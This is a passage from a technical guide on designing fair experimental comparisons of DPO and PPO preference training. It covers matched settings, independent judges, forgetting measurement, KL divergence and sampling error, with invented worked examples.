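The 2024 results describe how particular versions of DPO and PPO performed on models that are now old, when most teams saw the two methods as alternatives. The results are more useful today for their experimental designs than for how they ranked the methods. None of the six comparisons measured both methods' forgetting at an equal alignment gain with an independent judge.

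| Comparison | What it held equal | Did it measure forgetting? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model, apart from PPO's extra SFT step | Yes | RSF had a better curve than DPO, as judged by the reward model that RSF trained on |
| Li and colleagues | Starting model and questions, but not for the PPO-trained model | Yes for DPO, no for PPO | DPO can improve chat quality with little loss of visual knowledge |
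| Xu and colleagues | The target tasks | No | Well-tuned PPO can beat DPO on the target task |
| Ivison and colleagues | Preference data | Only the difference between the methods | PPO led in reasoning, coding and safety, and DPO in truthfulness |
| Tang and colleagues | Loss, starting model, labelled pairs and KL divergence | No | Fresh samples with a learned judge bring more gain for the same drift |
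| Janiak and colleagues | Starting model, training data and judge | No, apart from variety of replies | Both methods greatly improve safety, with different side effects on length |

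## Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison of DPO and PPO can address three questions, and an experiment designed for one often can't answer the others. A team should therefore choose its question before deciding what to hold equal.

### Choose the question

1. Does the loss function matter? Both methods should then learn from the same kind of replies, scored by the same judge. PPO is designed for replies that the model has just written, so its fair opponent is online DPO rather than standard DPO.
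2. Does fresh sampling matter? The loss then stays the same, and only the age of the replies varies. PPO isn't needed. Tang and colleagues used this design with the IPO loss, and Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used it with DPO.
3. Which whole recipe serves a user better? Each method may then use whatever a competent team would give it, including extra prompts, a large reward model and any remedy for forgetting. The costs to the user, mainly labels and computing, should be equal.

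If PPO causes less forgetting than DPO in a comparison of complete training recipes, the difference may not come from PPO's loss function at all. DPO might limit forgetting just as well if it were trained on fresh samples from the current model.

| | Loss function | Fresh sampling | Whole recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Same | Same | Same |
| Warm-up training | Same | Same | Each method's usual one |
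| Preference pairs | Same | Same prompts and judge | Same |
| Extra prompts | None, or the same | None, or the same | Allowed |
| Reward model | Same judge for both | Same judge for old and new replies | Any, if its labels count towards the cost |
| Tuning | Same number of runs | Same number of runs | Same total cost |
| Stopping rule | Same | Same | Same |
| Limit on reply length | Same | Same | Same in testing |
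| Compute or samples | Same number of sampled replies | Same number of updates | Same total cost |
| Remedies for forgetting | None, or the same | None, or the same | Each method's best |

### Starting checkpoint and warm-up

For the first two questions, both runs need the same starting checkpoint and the same reference policy. If one method gets a warm-up, such as SFT on the chosen replies, the other should get it too, because a warm-up can help one method more than the other. Xu and colleagues gave their model an extra round of SFT on the safe replies in SafeRLHF, which raised the share of safe replies from 55.4% to 71.8% after DPO, but only from 99.5% to 99.6% after PPO.

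Starting methods from the same model can also reverse their ranking. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight offline preference methods, including DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO normally skips the separate SFT stage and adds an SFT term to its loss. Trained that way, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. When ORPO started from the same SFT model as DPO and dropped the SFT term, its win rate was 24.1%.

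A warm-up also changes the baseline for forgetting. To isolate the effect of the loss function, the team should measure forgetting from the checkpoint after the warm-up, which is the reference policy. The warm-up can cause forgetting that affects users too, so a comparison of full recipes should also report scores from before it.

### Preference pairs and extra prompts

Even when both methods learn from the same pairs, the result may hold only for those pairs, so it is better to compare them on two or three datasets than on one. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five datasets. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding. On a dataset named Nectar, the score fell to 39.0 with DPO and rose to 45.6 with PPO. On UltraFeedback, it rose to 45.9 with DPO and 47.7 with PPO. The six-point drop with DPO would not have shown up in a comparison that used only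 UltraFeedback.

For the first two questions, PPO should use only the prompts from the pairs. For the third, extra prompts without pairs are a legitimate advantage, but they can do harm. Ivison and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With UltraFeedback prompts, its reasoning score rose from 58.6 to 60.8. When they mixed in math and code prompts while keeping the total number of prompts the same, the score fell to 40.6. The same change lowered a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score by only 0.8 points, so the large drop may come from one failed run. Even so, anyone relying on that run for a comparison would have attributed the drop to PPO, though it appeared only with the new prompts.

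### Access to a reward model

A reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO adds no new human labels. But an off-the-shelf reward model gives PPO more information about people's preferences than DPO gets from the original pairs, because its developers trained it on other preference data. Using the same reward model to label DPO's pairs corrects this imbalance.

The reward model's size also matters. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one trained on the same pairs, PPO's score on GSM8K rose from 53.0 to 58.0, but the average over all their tests rose by only 0.6 points. A reward model that starts from the same checkpoint as the policy is better for comparing loss functions, because DPO and PPO are equivalent only if their policy and reward classes match, and this setup comes closest to that. A team comparing whole training recipes can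 use a larger reward model if it counts the extra compute.

### When to stop, and how long replies may be

Ivison and colleagues trained one model with PPO for three passes over the prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but its GSM8K score peaked after one pass and its IFEval score after about half a pass. Picking the checkpoint with the best chat score would therefore have selected a model that had already become worse at math and following instructions.

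For a study of forgetting, it's best to save checkpoints at regular intervals and test them all, since each one adds a point to the trade-off curve. If the team needs a single model from each method, it should decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint and use the same rule for both. The rule can use a judge's score on held-out prompts, but not the lowest training or validation loss, because the DPO and PPO losses measure different things. It also shouldn't use the tests of old abilities, because picking the checkpoint that scores best on them makes forgetting look smaller than it is.

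Both runs should have the same limit on reply length, in training and in testing. PPO code may also encourage short replies. Ivison and colleagues gave a large negative reward, such as −10, to any reply that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before it was finished, and the DPO loss has no such term. The test limit can also make a model seem to have forgotten a skill. If preference training lengthens a model's answers to mathematics problems from 300 to 600 tokens, and the test cuts answers off at 512, the score will fall sharply even though the model can still solve the problems.

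The team shouldn't force the finished models to write replies of equal length, because a change in length is one of the effects of training. Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model favoured long replies, so they divided the reward by length when choosing checkpoints. This is reasonable as long as the team does it for every method.

### Equal labels or equal compute

The count below uses Ivison and colleagues' settings for training the 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. For DPO, they made three passes over the pairs. For PPO, they trained the reward model for one pass, then sampled one reply to each prompt. The token counts assume an average reply of 300 tokens and leave out the prompts.

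| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 60,908 | 60,908 |
| Replies sampled during training | 0 | 60,908 |
| Tokens generated | 0 | 18.3 million |
| Reply tokens in policy updates | 109.6 million | 18.3 million |
| Reply tokens in reward-model updates | 0 | 36.5 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 3 days, plus about 10 hours for the reward model |

DPO trained the policy on six times as many tokens, yet PPO took about nine times as long. PPO was slower mainly because it samples new replies, which a model has to write token by token, and this sampling took up more than 95% of its training time. DPO trains on finished replies, which a model can process all at once. The ratio of nine is rough, because Ivison and colleagues used two sizes of computing cluster and don't say which one they used for DPO.

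With equal labels, the two runs therefore use very different amounts of compute. Giving DPO the same 82 hours as PPO would mean either 27 passes over the same pairs, which risks overfitting, or three passes over about 555,000 pairs, which requires nine times as many labels. Training the reward model alone takes more than 9 hours, so cutting PPO to 9 hours would mean training the reward model on fewer pairs, and the labels would again be unequal.

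A team can equalise both over the whole project instead of a single run by training nine DPO models for every PPO model. DPO then gets more attempts, which is acceptable for a question about recipes, since a user with a fixed budget could also try nine versions of DPO. For a question about the loss function, it makes more sense to match the number of sampled replies and updates, and report the hours separately.

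Two papers from 2026 show how to match one quantity at a time, although neither compares DPO with PPO. *VERPO* (2026), which introduces a reinforcement learning method, matches compute. It sets each task's budget at the GPU-hours used by a 200-step baseline run, and takes the saved checkpoint nearest to that budget from each of the other methods. Its new method had completed an average of 94 steps at that point.

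*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on protein models, giving both methods the same number of labels. Each could use 100, 500 or 1,000 scores from a scoring program. With 100 scores, the two were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average quality score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 throughout. A comparison at one number of labels may therefore miss a difference that appears at a larger number.

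Training time also depends on engineering, so a fair comparison should count tokens as well as hours. In a timing test, Ivison and colleagues cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12 by sampling replies to 512 prompts at once instead of 64. The number of training examples and updates stayed the same, and the average score fell by 0.6 points.

Matching KL divergence instead of compute, as Tang and colleagues did, works well for measuring how efficiently each method uses its drift, but it can hide differences in forgetting. If one method forgets more because it has to drift further for the same alignment gain, comparing the methods at equal drift removes that difference. A comparison of forgetting should instead use runs with equal alignment gain, even if their drift differs.

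### The same β doesn't make the methods equal

DPO and PPO take β from the same objective, but a given value means the same thing in both only at the exact optimum and only if the rewards are on the same scale, so using the same β does not by itself make the comparison fair. Small changes to the loss also change what β means. For example, length-normalised DPO divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the reply, so with 200-token replies a β of 5 acts like 0.025 in the standard loss.

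Separate sweeps lead to quite different values. Ivison and colleagues settled on 0.01 for DPO and five times that, 0.05, for PPO, or 0.0325 for PPO with larger reward models. Lanchantin and colleagues used 0.01 for DPO on chat prompts and a tenth of that, 0.001, for GRPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best value for DPO alone ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, depending on the model and the task.

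Each method therefore needs its own sweep over at least β and the learning rate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model family, reports sweeps of β, learning rate and batch size for both offline and online DPO. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the team should extend the range, because a better value may lie beyond it. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best learning rate was the highest they tried for Llama 3.1 8B and the lowest they tried for Mistral 7B. Ivison and colleagues' β of 0.05 for PPO was also the highest of the four values they list.

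A study of forgetting should keep every run in its hyperparameter sweep, not only the best one. With PPO, a lower β gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but a lower score on GSM8K. Choosing β by win rate alone would have favoured the setting that forgot more.

### How much unequal tuning can matter

Gorbatovski and colleagues' results suggest that tuning can matter more than the choice of method. They tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for most methods. One method, aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts by 43.4 points. After tuning, ASFT won 87.2% of comparisons, and the other seven methods won between 90.2% and 92.6%.

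Equal tuning didn't remove every difference between loss functions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the four methods whose loss compares the two replies in a pair, including DPO, had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard. The four whose loss raises or lowers each reply's probability separately had win rates of 13.5% to 17.3%. These experiments didn't include PPO or test forgetting.

PPO is also sensitive to implementation choices that researchers often treat as details. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on APPS, a set of programming problems. The starting model solved 38.6% of the easiest problems, and training it with a basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a moving reference model to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. A team that found heavy forgetting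 with the basic version might attribute it to PPO itself when the cause was a small batch size.

Implementation details matter for DPO too. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and found that raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser, made this less common.

A larger hyperparameter sweep gives a method an advantage, just as keeping the best of several seeds does. If scores differ only by chance, the best of 24 runs will be about 1.95 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four will be only 1.03 above it. A trade-off curve from 24 runs will also look better than one from four, even if the methods are identical.

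Limited compute is the main reason for unequal sweeps. Each of Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so a grid of six values of β and four learning rates takes 24 to 48 GPU-days for one method. If PPO takes nine times as long, few teams can run the same grid for it. A smaller grid for both methods is then fairer than a full grid for DPO and a single PPO run.

### Intermediate runs that separate the causes

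Standard DPO and PPO differ in who judges the replies, who writes them, when they are written and how the model learns from them. Comparing only these two runs can't show which difference matters. A team can add runs that change one thing at a time:

1. DPO on the stored pairs with their original labels.
2. DPO on the same pairs after the reward model has relabelled them. If it disagrees with a quarter of the labels, the chosen and rejected replies swap places in a quarter of the pairs.
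3. DPO on pairs that the starting model writes once, before training, and the reward model labels.
4. DPO on fresh pairs that the current model writes during training and the reward model labels.
5. PPO with the same reward model and the KL penalty.
6. PPO without the KL penalty.

| Contrast | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs, original labels or relabelled | The source of the labels | Less noise in the labels, and new errors from the reward model |
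| DPO on relabelled stored pairs or on the starting model's pairs | Who wrote the replies | How close the replies are to the model, and how good they are |
| DPO on the starting model's pairs or on fresh pairs | Whether the replies keep up with the model | The timing of the replies, and their greater variety |
| DPO on fresh pairs or PPO with the KL penalty | The update rule as a whole | The loss, the size of the score gaps, clipping, the value model and the sampled KL penalty |
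| PPO with or without the KL penalty | The sampled KL penalty | Less forgetting, and a smaller gain, unless the team compares at equal gain |

DPO has no counterpart to the last run, because β multiplies its whole gradient and setting β to zero stops training. A team can instead test the sampled penalty by adding it to DPO, as Song and colleagues did with HyPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment on chat prompts covers part of this list. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same off-the-shelf reward model to judge the replies in every run. For offline DPO, the starting model generated all the replies. For the other DPO runs, they updated the model that generated the replies every ten training steps, every five steps or every step. The last run used GRPO instead of PPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge.

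| Run | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 39.4% |
| DPO, new replies from an updated model every 10 steps | 61.1% |
| DPO, every 5 steps | 58.5% |
| DPO, every step | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 59.1% |

Keeping the replies up to date accounts for most of the improvement over offline DPO, and updating them every ten steps was enough. The update rule made little difference. Online DPO was slightly ahead here, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard with the same judge, 54.3% to 50.4%.

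The experiment provides much less evidence about forgetting. Online DPO on chat prompts lowered the model's accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 47.4% to 35.0%, so fresh samples didn't prevent this decline. But Lanchantin and colleagues give no mathematics scores for the offline DPO and GRPO models they trained on chat. Those scores could have shown whether fresh sampling or the update rule affects forgetting.

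Xu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF lacked a DPO run on relabelled stored pairs. Average scores from an outside reward model were 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between the other two. But it differed from ordinary DPO in both the replies and the source of the labels, and the improvement could come from either. The missing run would have helped to separate their effects.

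If a team can do only one extra run, the best choice is DPO on fresh pairs, because it shows how much of the difference between DPO and PPO comes from the data and how much comes from the update rule.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how the team ran it. A report should state:

- which of the three questions it addresses;
- the starting checkpoint, any warm-up, and the scores on every test before and after the warm-up;
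- the number of preference pairs, who wrote and labelled the replies, and any extra prompts;
- the reward model's size, starting checkpoint and training data;
- the exact loss in which β appears, any rescaling of the rewards, and any updates to the reference policy;
- every setting tried for each method, with the number of seeds, failed runs and restarts;
- the stopping rule and the data used to choose checkpoints;
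- the number of labels, generated tokens and training tokens, with the hours and hardware;
- the limits on reply length and the average length before and after training;
- any remedy for forgetting, and whether both methods had it;
- the version of each test and judge, since *Apertus 1.5* notes that its own scores are comparable only within a table because these changed between experiments.

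## Measuring the trade-off, with a worked example

An error in measuring either alignment gain or forgetting can change which method appears to have the better trade-off curve. Gain is easier to mismeasure because DPO and PPO each train on something close to a popular measure of it.

### Judges that favour one method

PPO trains to raise its reward model's score, so measuring gain with that reward model favours PPO, just as it favoured RSF on the plot by Lin and colleagues. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose the score is a reply's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero. The expected quality of a reply with a given score is then

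$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}]=\text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the variance of the error is 43% of the variance of quality, a score of 10 implies an expected quality of only 7. Under the formula, expected quality always rises with the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality eventually fell while the score kept rising, so the formula understates the problem late in training. An outside check is therefore most important for the PPO runs with the highest scores.

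Kim and colleagues measured gain by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, a metric that favours DPO. A pair counts as correct if the model gives the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one, which is close to what the DPO loss trains. PPO doesn't train its policy on stored replies, so the policy can learn to write better replies without ranking the stored ones any better.

Length also affects ranking accuracy. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a chosen reply of 200 tokens totals −200 and a rejected reply of 100 tokens totals −100. The pair would not count as correct until the model closed that gap of 100, no matter how good its own replies had become. Ranking accuracy is a doubtful measure even for comparing one DPO run with another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports little or no correlation between DPO's win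 rates and the share of pairs its implicit reward ranked correctly.

### Choosing an independent judge

The most direct judges are people who didn't label the training pairs. A language model can replace them if it neither labelled those pairs nor served as the reward model. Both trained models should answer the same held-out prompts, and the judge should compare each answer with one from the same baseline model, such as the reference policy. Showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders cancels any preference for the answer shown first.

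A judge can make mistakes without making the comparison unfair, as long as the mistakes don't depend on the method. Suppose that in 80% of comparisons, the judge picks the reply people prefer. A true win rate of 60% is then measured as 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. Both methods' leads over the opponent shrink by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the judge overrates long replies and only one method's model produces them, that method's measured gain will be too high. To detect this, a team can have people judge a sample of replies from each method and check whether the judge's errors favor one of them.

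Reply length needs a separate check because DPO's replies tended to be longer and PPO's shorter in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues. Suppose a trained model's reply is longer than the opponent's on 800 of 1,000 prompts and wins 60% of those comparisons. On the other 200 prompts, its reply is shorter and wins 40%. The raw win rate is 56%, but weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 50%. A finer method is to fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model and the difference in length, then calculate the win rate at a difference of zero.

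A team should still report the raw win rate, because a longer reply may contain something useful. Correcting for length doesn't remove every bias. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, DPO models trained with a length penalty still over-optimised.

### A simulated "gold" judge

A trade-off curve takes many runs, and having people judge them all is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as chosen. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

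When they optimised a policy against a proxy with PPO, the gold model's score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where π<sub>init</sub> is the starting policy, and α and β<sub>RL</sub> are fitted constants unrelated to the KL coefficient β. With α = 1 and β<sub>RL</sub> = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20, and drops to 0.79 by the time it reaches 100. The proxy's score wouldn't reveal such a fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the same formula also fits DPO, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score.

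To compare DPO with PPO in this way, a team would train DPO on the gold model's labels, fit PPO's reward model to the same labels, and score both policies with the gold model. Tang and colleagues used a similar design to compare online and offline IPO. However, the gold model only simulates human judgment. Its labels lack the disagreement found among people, and a network may learn another network's preferences more easily than human ones.

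The amount of data also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Performance grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the KL divergence allowed. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, further drift brings no more gain but could still cause forgetting. These experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and a reweighted policy, so they don't show where DPO or PPO would reach that limit.

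### Which old abilities to test

The baseline for forgetting is the reference policy, and the team should test it with the same prompts, scorer and sampling settings as the trained models. A score copied from a published table may come from a different prompt or answer format, and that difference can change the score by more than forgetting does.

The tests must cover abilities outside the preference goal. Lin and colleagues used common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation, which have little to do with being helpful and harmless. Shenfeld and colleagues included IFEval and TruthfulQA among their six tests of forgetting, which was reasonable after training on mathematics or chemistry. But preference training may aim to improve what these two tests measure, which is following instructions and avoiding false claims. Better scores on them would then count as alignment gain and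 could hide losses elsewhere.

A test score also needs room to rise and fall. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the starting model got only two of 160 tool calls wrong, so training could hardly improve its score. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score that starts at 27% can hardly fall, because guessing gives 25%.

An average loss should be reported alongside the loss on each task, because the average depends on which tasks are included. The average over the three tasks in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* was 11.4 points, although the loss on two of them was less than 4.

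Even the score on one task can hide losses, because gains offset them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) separately counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training but wrongly afterwards, and those that changed from wrong to right. It corrects both counts for chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting 125 right. If it guesses afresh after training, about 94 of those correct guesses become wrong and about 94 wrong guesses become right. Without the correction, the model would seem to have forgotten about 94 answers, although its knowledge hadn't changed.

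### Lost abilities and hidden ones

When a score falls, the model may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but not show it on the test. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* separates some of these cases by sorting answers into four classes: broken format, exact match, correct after normalisation, and wrong. Normalisation removed the apparent collapse on the extraction task.

Format errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy on the labelling task. Even if every answer that broke the format were counted as correct, final accuracy would be only 74.2%. Wrong choices among the permitted labels therefore account for almost 20 points of the drop.

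Several changes to a test can bring a hidden ability back:

- *Format:* accept equivalent answers, and put worked examples in the prompt.
- *Refusal:* count refusals separately, then compare the two models on the questions that both answered.
- *Length:* raise the token limit and count how many answers it still cuts off.
- *Choice of answer:* compare the probability of the correct answer with those of plausible wrong ones.

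The reference policy must also be tested with worked examples in the prompt. If it scores 70 without them and 74 with them, and the trained model scores 62 and 73, measured forgetting falls from 8 points to 1. Most of the apparent loss is therefore an ability the trained model still has but doesn't show without the examples. A report should give both figures, because the loss still affects users who don't know which prompt restores the ability.

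A fall in the probability of the correct answer can be a poor guide to how much accuracy was lost. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the log-probability per token of the correct answer fell by 0.15 on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on labelling. The fall on labelling was 1.4 times that on tool calls, but the loss of accuracy was almost nine times as large. It is more informative to compare the change for correct answers with the change for wrong ones. On extraction, correct answers lost less probability than well-formed wrong answers in all eight seeds, which fits the small change in accuracy.

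Benchmark scores can mix real losses with changes in format, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. This suggests that SFT changed more than the format of the answers, but it doesn't show which abilities suffered.

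### Measuring KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence often predicts forgetting, but two teams that measure it differently may disagree about which model drifted further. In the invented example below, one model has collapsed onto a single reply, a known risk with PPO. The other has moved half its probability to a rare reply, which can happen with DPO when no preference comparison included that reply.

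| Model | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | KL(trained‖reference) | KL(reference‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Shifted to a rare reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

KL(trained‖reference), the direction used in the RLHF objective, is larger for the shifted model, while KL(reference‖trained) is larger for the collapsed model. A comparison should report both, measured on the preference prompts and on prompts that use abilities the model had before this training.

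Estimating KL(trained‖reference) requires replies sampled from the trained model, and estimating KL(reference‖trained) requires replies sampled from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that if SFT trained the reference policy on the chosen replies, those replies can replace the reference policy's samples. The fall in their average log-probability then approximates KL(reference‖trained). In its experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as this KL grew, so some loss of probability on the chosen replies came with improvement.

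Reply length and numerical precision also affect the estimate. At 0.05 per token, a 300-token reply contributes 15 to the total and a 100-token reply contributes 5, so a method that writes longer replies can appear to have drifted further. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but the RLHF objective uses the total. DPO margins come from the same kind of log ratio, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that some were up to 3.4 times as large with compressed 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights. A fair comparison therefore needs the same precision for both methods.

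Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. In their experiments, PPO diverged far more than best-of-*n* sampling for similar gains. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding gain, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. They didn't test DPO, but the same reasoning applies to it. KL divergence is still useful for tracking a single run, because it followed a regular pattern within each method, but alignment gain is a better scale for comparing methods.

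### The worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A team trains three models with each method, using different settings, and measures gain and forgetting in points. PPO's gain is 30% lower when scored by an independent judge than when scored by its own reward model. DPO's gain is the same with either scorer.

| Run | DPO gain | DPO forgetting | PPO gain, own reward model | PPO gain, independent judge | PPO forgetting |
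|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 8 | 1.5 | 10 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Last | 11 | 4.0 | 14 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

DPO's middle run lost 1.5 points to forgetting and PPO's last run lost 3.8, so comparing these two runs favours DPO. But measured by PPO's reward model, the PPO run gained 14 points and the DPO run only 8.

At an equal gain of 10, the team can read PPO's forgetting from its middle run, which lost 1.8 points. DPO has no run at that level, so the team draws a straight line between its runs at 8 and 11:

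$$1.5+\frac{10-8}{11-8}\times(4.0-1.5)=3.17$$

By this estimate, PPO forgets 1.37 points less than DPO at a gain of 10. The straight line probably overstates DPO's forgetting, because each further point of gain adds more forgetting than the one before. If DPO's curve bends upwards throughout, its forgetting at this gain lies between 2.0 and 3.17. That whole range is above PPO's 1.8, but another DPO run near this gain would give a better estimate than any interpolation.

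The independent judge reverses the result. PPO's middle run now has a gain of 7, still with 1.8 points of forgetting. DPO's forgetting at that gain is

$$0.5+\frac{7-4}{8-4}\times(1.5-0.5)=1.25$$

DPO forgets 0.55 points less, and its curve is lower at every gain both methods cover. A 16% cut would have put PPO's middle run on DPO's curve. A modest bias in the reward model can therefore decide the comparison without changing the forgetting scores.

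### Sampling error

Neither gap is reliable if the forgetting scores come from 1,000 questions. For a model with an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}}=1.55\text{ points}$$

If the team treats the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 2.19 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 4.3 points. It runs from −2.9 to 5.7 for PPO's lead of 1.37 points and from −3.7 to 4.8 for DPO's lead of 0.55, so both intervals include zero. Interpolation averages two DPO runs, which could lower the standard error to a little under 2 points, but both intervals would still include zero.

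Gain also has sampling error, since a win rate near 50% on 800 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points. Near a gain of 10, DPO's forgetting rises by 0.83 points for each point of gain, so this error alone makes DPO's forgetting at equal gain uncertain by about 1.5 points.

#### Paired questions and more questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then add almost nothing to the error. If *b* is the share that only DPO gets right and *c* the share that only PPO gets right, the standard error of the difference is

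$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Two models trained from the same reference policy usually agree on most questions, so comparing them question by question measures the gap between them more precisely. If they differ on 10% of 1,000 questions, this paired analysis lowers the standard error from 2.19 points to 1.00, with no extra testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than unpaired analysis. PPO's lead of 1.37 points is still below the 1.96 points needed to establish a difference at the 95% confidence level.

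Adding more questions reduces the error further, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. The table gives the number of questions at which the 95% interval would just exclude zero.

| Observed gap | Unpaired questions | Paired questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 points | 9,900 | 2,060 |
| 0.55 points | 61,000 | 12,700 |

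A team planning an experiment needs about twice these numbers. If the true gap is exactly as large as expected, an experiment with the listed number has only a 50% chance of detecting it. Doubling the number raises that chance to about 80%.

The calculation also assumes that questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. With ten questions on each of 100 passages and a correlation of 0.3 between answers on the same passage, the standard error for one model rises from 1.55 to almost 3 points. Sampling ten answers to each of 100 questions causes the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that allowing for repeated answers can more than triple the standard error. Treating each passage or question, with all its answers, as one unit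 corrects for this.

#### Training seeds

Even with unlimited test questions, the team can only compare the two particular models it trained. To compare the methods, it has to train several models with each method, using different seeds. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the change in accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 2.28 points on extraction and 1.56 points on tool calls.

The next table shows the standard error of the difference between DPO and PPO, in points, assuming that each method has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that the two sources of error are independent.

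| Design | From questions | From seeds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, unpaired, one seed each | 2.19 | 2.12 | 3.05 |
| 1,000 questions, paired, one seed each | 1.00 | 2.12 | 2.35 |
| 4,000 questions, paired, one seed each | 0.50 | 2.12 | 2.18 |
| 4,000 questions, paired, five seeds each | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 4,000 questions, paired, 20 seeds each | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Once the team pairs its questions, extra seeds help far more than extra questions. PPO's lead of 1.37 points is distinguishable from zero only in the last row, and DPO's lead of 0.55 points isn't distinguishable from zero in any row. Few teams can run PPO 20 times at one setting, so most comparisons can detect a difference of several points but not a difference of one.

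Two methods can forget by different amounts even when the measured difference isn't significant. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* tests for equality directly by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero. On tool calls, the interval based on seeds ran from −4.6 to −2.5 and passed. The interval based on questions ran from −5.3 to −2.0 and failed, because the losses were concentrated on a few questions. In the worked example, a 5-point limit would be far too wide, since no model forgot more than 4 points. The team should set the limit before the experiment, at the smallest difference that would matter to users.

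### Picking the best of many runs

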